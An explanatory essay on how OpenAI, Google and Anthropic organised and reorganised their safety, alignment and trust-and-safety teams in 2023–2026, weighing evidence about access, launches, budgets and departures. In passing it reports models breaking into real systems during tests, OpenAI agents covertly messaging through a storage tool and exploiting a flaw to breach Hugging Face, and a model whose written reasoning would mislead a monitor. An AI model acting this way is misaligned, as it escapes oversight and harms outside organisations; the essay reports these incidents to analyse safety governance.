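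Mythos 5 could often state the right rule and then break it, whereas in the policy failures Willner described, moderators or a model misunderstood a rule. A trust-and-safety team that checked only whether Mythos 5 understood the policy would have passed it. An alignment researcher would want to see what it did when the rule got in the way of finishing a task.

In both the British incident and Anthropic's, preventing harm to outsiders also depended on ordinary computer security. Better isolation would have kept Claude away from real organisations in Anthropic's tests, whatever was wrong with its reasoning. At AISI, the security team noticed the data transfers without having to work out why the model acted as it did. A company that combined its trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers but left out its security engineers could make the same mistake again.

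### Robinson's resignation

Bot Mutiny reported that by early October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing records of what its agents might have done, and had notified a sixth Australian government site accessed by the agents. The same week, The Atlantic published a resignation essay by David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

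The flattering update fits Robinson's complaint that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI released it, saw the problem within days and put the old version back. Robinson was more worried about events that a company can't undo by restoring an old model, such as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

He also described a later failure, after the company had strengthened its defences. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. An agent that acted once every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time. The alarm worked, so the missing part was either an automatic stop or a person on duty with the authority to stop the run. Trust-and-safety teams already keep people on call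 for emergencies involving users, and training runs may now need something similar.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from industries that prevent accidents. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Unlike Sutskever, who also made a nuclear comparison, Robinson was criticising how the whole company worked. Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers can't supply that experience simply by working more closely together. He also wanted researchers to work out how to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, a central aim of alignment research, before companies build much stronger ones.

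OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said it was improving the security of its test environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and expanding real-time monitoring. OpenAI had some evidence that it would hold back models, since that week it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

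The cancelled launch is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product. It doesn't fully address Robinson's concerns, because the worst incidents he cited happened during testing and training, before any launch. His essay is one person's account of a large company, and he left partly because he thought reform from inside was unlikely. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

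### Interpretability research with an 18-month horizon

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had aimed to fully explain how neural networks work, announced that it would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand AI systems' inner workings before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already shifted in a similar way, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

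Anthropic already runs monitors based on its translation tools on models in use. Because these monitors look at a model's internal activity, they could help in a case like that of Mythos 5, whose written reasoning would have misled a monitor that read it. But Lindsey acknowledged that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic was also cautious in its September assessment, where the interpretability evidence only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state.

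The change brings the work of some alignment researchers closer to that of trust-and-safety staff. Running a monitor on a product with millions of users takes much the same skills as running an abuse classifier. Trust-and-safety staff can't check an alarm based on a model's internal activity by reading the conversation alone, so they will need researchers to explain what the alarm means.

It is still undecided whether someone from research, trust and safety or security will have the authority to stop a model when such a monitor raises an alarm at night. An 18-month deadline also favours problems that researchers can already see in current models. Someone will still have to work on faults that might appear only in much more capable systems, and a team that has promised results by mid-2028 may have little time for them.

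## What company reorganisations did to each group

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI created and closed several safety teams, then put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. Google moved about 90 people who assess its models' risks from its AI laboratory to the department that lobbies governments. Anthropic kept trust and safety separate from alignment research, with a small research group in between. These cases show that a separate team can lose its leaders and computing power, and that a company with a merged structure can still hold back a model. They are weaker evidence on whether trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers belong together, because OpenAI's merger apparently left out many of the people who deal with abusive or distressed users.

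### OpenAI's separate teams

In 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work roughly by how advanced the AI was. Safety Systems worked on models already in use, a preparedness team tested new models for dangerous capabilities, and Superalignment, founded in July, worked on AI more capable than people. Superalignment planned to build, within four years, an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese overview of the leading companies' safety teams.

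The team soon produced research with no immediate commercial use, which a team with product deadlines might never have done. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. With a training adjustment that encouraged it to rely more on its own answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

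OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research teams, and co-founder John Schulman took over the alignment work. Leike complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that new employees often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier ones had come from AI research or safety, and that by August OpenAI had also hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. Schulman left for Anthropic the same month.

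The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Some of its work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Brundage's difficulties were partly about what he could publish. Fortune (2024) compared them with Altman's earlier criticism of Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. A company can restrict or criticise what researchers publish regardless of whom they report to.

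OpenAI had created its Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on 25 September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. By February 2026 it had closed the team and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and OpenAI confirmed that the others had new roles, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026).

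Mission Alignment was probably not Superalignment's successor, although some accounts treat it as one. It had seven people and a brief to promote the company's mission, so it could not have replaced a large research programme. Its closure is therefore weaker evidence about alignment research than its name suggests.

All three teams closed when their leaders left or changed jobs. A well-known researcher can attract staff and press executives for resources, but a team that depends on one person is easy to close once that person leaves. Supporters of separate teams would need to ask for support that doesn't depend on the leader, such as a budget that a new leader inherits.

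### The merger under Mia Glaese

In July 2026, Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, becoming interim head of safety systems under Glaese, and Heidecke told colleagues that he was leaving, according to Zeff's WIRED report, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026). The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

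Chen's main reason was that faster training and releases had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is a sensible reason to merge, because delays between departments matter more when release cycles are shorter. If two departments exchanged findings at a weekly meeting, each question would wait three and a half days on average, and three rounds of questions would take about ten days. That is 6 per cent of a six-month release cycle but a quarter of a six-week one.

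Short cycles also make it harder for a safety team to persuade the executives responsible for producing the model to accept a delay, since two more weeks of testing would lengthen a six-week cycle by a third. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the reporting line through Glaese to Chen matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left.

Heidecke's exit is poor evidence for either view. WIRED reported that he left after the reorganisation, but not that he left because of it. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders. It also offered a generous explanation, that a young industry is still working out where safety checks belong, and acknowledged having no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting checks to release products faster.

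The merger apparently did not join trust-and-safety staff with alignment researchers. OpenAI's job advertisements show that it puts some trust-and-safety analysts in customer support and others in its "Go To Market" department. The changes Chen announced covered teams that make models safe and brought them closer to the researchers who make models more capable. In the same week, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added go-to-market strategy to his responsibility for products. Some trust-and-safety analysts may therefore have ended up further from the alignment researchers than before, with different executives setting each group's priorities.

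OpenAI held back models after the merger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by late August the company was delaying a model called Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. In October it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests. This is some evidence against critics' fear that a safety team under the research chief could never delay a product. But the August delay followed a public disaster, when executives had their own reasons to be careful. Stronger evidence would be a costly delay that the safety team requested before anything had gone wrong.

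OpenAI also admitted that "some early signals" of the Hugging Face break-in could have led it to respond sooner. Its agents had used a software-storage tool as an improvised message board, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI probably missed some of the warnings before the merger, since they came weeks before the break-in and the break-in came within weeks of the merger. It would therefore be unfair to blame the merger.

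### The dispute over the preparedness team

Before 2026, the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a hands-on job in healthcare AI, and OpenAI gave responsibility for safety governance to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In early 2026, OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness to deal with what Altman called "severe risks", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

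In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web included both statements in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which it updated after OpenAI objected. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Despite the denial, the two sides' accounts overlap. The newspaper wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cyber attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether people organised this way still form a team. OpenAI's reply, as Constantin quotes it, does not mention the head of preparedness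 it had hired that year.

Dividing the work by subject means that biologists judge the biological tests, which they can do better than a general manager. But it risks leaving combinations of abilities untested. A model might be slightly too weak to design a dangerous pathogen and slightly too weak to break into a well-defended laboratory, yet good enough at both to help someone steal a design and adapt it. A biology specialist and a security specialist could each pass that model. Constantin writes that no single team now "holds the whole picture". OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but she would need time and staff to look for such combinations herself.

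The reported closure came soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the company described the change as streamlining before a planned sale of shares to the public. CTech put OpenAI's possible value at $1 trillion. Investors might want a simpler company, but another break-in might alarm them, so it is hard to say whether the planned sale made the closure more or less likely.

This also matters to trust-and-safety staff, because a fraud investigator who sees a customer trying to get help with a weapon needs to know whom to call. Three specialists with clear subjects might be easier to find than one general team, as long as someone is responsible for cases that fit none of them.

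### Google's responsibility staff

In 2022, Google moved RESIN, a team that reviewed products for ethical problems, into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said the move would make governance more centralised. WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that some members feared they would spend more time protecting Google than preventing harm to consumers. Google later divided the team.

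In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had just joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing AI. Google had divided its responsibility staff between the laboratory that trained its models and the team that handled abuse of its products.

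In August 2026, Google announced that DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, would move to global affairs. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the transfer was due to finish in early September. The team works on concerns from both sides of the debate. It tests whether models will help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it studies how users behave and how chatbots affect them psychologically.

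Google said it was bringing together the teams responsible for safety to give them more influence over models and products. Helen King, the vice-president in charge, promised that the team would keep its remit, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important.

Staff told managers that moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team into Google's global affairs group would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the Gemini teams' work, and some asked to transfer to research groups, according to the Wall Street Journal's report as summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a fear that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity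 threats in new models.

Their concern about independence is reasonable, but the people who tested models for dangerous knowledge were not fully independent at DeepMind either, because they worked for the laboratory that wanted to release those models. In global affairs they are further from the laboratory's deadlines, but they now belong to a department that has to persuade governments to trust Google. A bad test result would embarrass a lobbyist who is telling legislators that Google's own tests make a new law unnecessary. A team that reported to the board, or to a risk officer with no product or policy goals, would avoid both conflicts.

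Their concern about access is harder to answer. Alignment researchers mostly stayed at DeepMind. 苗 describes its AGI Safety and Alignment team, led by Rohin Shah, as concentrating on severe harms from more advanced AI instead of patching current products. The same department includes Gemini Safety, which trains current models to behave safely. If a tester finds that Gemini gives too much help with a toxin, the people who can retrain it now work in another part of the company. King can guarantee the tester an account on the right systems, but informal contact, such as hearing from a researcher at lunch that next month's model behaves oddly, is much harder to guarantee.

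### Anthropic's two departments

Anthropic's Safeguards department is separate from the alignment researchers Leike leads. The Safeguards Research team studies the problems that Safeguards staff work on, but it belongs to the alignment side.

Mrinank Sharma led Safeguards Research until February 2026. Sharma's public resignation letter listed work that would interest both professions: studying the causes of sycophancy, building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting those defences into use. That is some evidence that a group between two departments can get research into a product.

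Sharma also warned in the letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma did not describe a dispute over a launch, a budget or a manager, and hoped to write and perhaps study poetry. Critics of Anthropic can fairly cite the letter as a sign of strain, but it isn't evidence of whether the strain would have been better or worse with both groups in one department.

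Anthropic has been gaining alignment researchers from its rivals. Andrea Vallone joined from OpenAI, and some months later, in June 2026, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy announced a move there from Google DeepMind, hoping to align models during training. These moves make departures from other companies harder to interpret, because a researcher may leave a tolerable job for a better offer.

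### Access, launches, budgets and departures

The table compares what is known about the main arrangements.

| | OpenAI's Superalignment, 2023–24 | OpenAI after the July 2026 merger | Google's responsibility team in global affairs | Anthropic's two departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Had OpenAI's models for research | One executive over safety and alignment research | Google promised no change; staff feared less | Safeguards staff work with training teams |
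| Say over launches | Not its main job | Company delayed one model and cancelled another | Staff feared less independence | Little is public |
| Budget | Did not receive its promised computing power | Little is public | Google promised the same headcount and computing resources | Little is public |
| Departures | Both leaders left | Several senior safety staff left that summer | Some staff asked to transfer | Sharma left; Vallone and Conmy joined |

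OpenAI's promise to Superalignment is the only budget case with both a figure and a reported outcome, and the company did not keep it. King's promise about headcount is unusually easy to check, because Google will have broken it if the team has 60 people in a year, however the team is organised. Computing power is harder to check from outside, and a team can lose ground even if its allowance stays constant. If Google doubled its spending on training without raising the team's allowance, the testers would have half as much computing power relative to the models they test.

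Departure counts are easy to misread. 苗 counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. If the company had 15 such posts and a fifth of the people in them left each year, it would lose six in two years without any unusual discontent. The loss of about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff by August 2024 is more striking because it was nearly half the team, but interpreting it also requires knowing how many of the company's other researchers left over the same period.

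The people who left also did different jobs. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke and Achiam alongside Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, who was head of ethics for less than a year. None was a fraud investigator or a child-safety analyst. People in those jobs may well have left too, but newspapers seldom report their departures.

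The incidents of summer 2026 also give no reason to prefer one structure. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real systems during tests, although OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams while Anthropic had separate departments. A company with any of these structures could have isolated its test environments better.

### What else was changing

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams while it was replacing much of its leadership. Within about a month, it lost Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. According to Axios, Brockman was building a new team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One unnamed source described the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may be unfair to the safety staff who left, and people can interpret the same departures in opposite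 ways. If safety has less influence at OpenAI next year, observers won't know whether to blame the reporting line or the new executives.

Google was under similar pressure. On 5 August 2026, three weeks before news of the responsibility team's move, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind to concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Koray Kavukcuoglu, based in California, took charge without the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was absorbing the laboratory and that power was moving from London to California. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a call for "absolute intention and velocity" on the Gemini models and reports that the change followed strong criticism from employees and several prominent departures. The responsibility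 team would probably have lost some influence in those months even if it had not moved.

Competition could also push every company to favour speed over safety. 苗 summarises a 2026 paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute that models a race to build human-level AI. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays the finish. When the industry's total resources are fixed, adding competitors shifts more of them to speed. If the model is right, safety teams will lose resources as competition increases, whether they are separate or merged, and a reorganisation that happened at the same time would seem to have caused the loss.

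Problems seen after a reorganisation may also have caused it, since companies tend to reorganise when something already works badly. Chen merged the teams because coordination was poor, so poor coordination in the following months might be left over from before the merger. A comparison with a company that did not reorganise would help, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and none is a good match for another.

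### Who is free to speak

Much of the evidence about these changes comes from people who left. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit papers included terms against criticising the company, which could put a departing employee's shares at risk. Leike criticised OpenAI anyway, but others may have kept quiet, so complaints from that period could understate how unhappy people were.

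Public testimony can also exaggerate unhappiness. Suppose 30 people in a safety department of 100 think a merger was a mistake. Nine of them resign, and three of those nine publish their reasons. Readers see three critical letters and no favourable ones, although most of the department had no objection. But letters alone don't show how many people objected, because the same three could come from a department where 60 people objected and most were afraid to say so.

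Staff who stay have reasons to be careful about what they say. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outsiders within the norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such work and to honour Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. The letter gives only their side of a personnel dispute, but its concern about unclear rules is worth taking seriously, because researchers who can't tell what is allowed will probably say less.

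Some current employees have spoken up. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A petition is safer to sign than a personal letter because a company can't easily fire 394 people. It is also less informative, since a signature doesn't show whether someone's manager listens or whose tests get postponed. The executives who stay, such as Chen and King, can describe those things in detail, but defending the new structure is part of their job.

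Almost none of the public testimony about the reorganisations comes from trust-and-safety staff. The people who published letters or appeared in headlines mostly worked in alignment, preparedness or policy research. An analyst who reviews abuse cases has less to gain by speaking publicly, so the lack of testimony doesn't show that the reorganisations left trust-and-safety staff unharmed.

Google may offer a better comparison over the next year. Its responsibility staff changed departments while its alignment researchers stayed at DeepMind, and both groups have the same competitors and the same new leaders. For several launches before and after September 2026, Google could record how many days before launch each group receives the finished model and how often each group's findings change it. If the responsibility team's access fell from 30 days to 10 while the alignment team's stayed at 30,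 faster release schedules would be unlikely to explain the drop. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two groups test for different things and some of the responsibility team's best-connected people may have transferred out.
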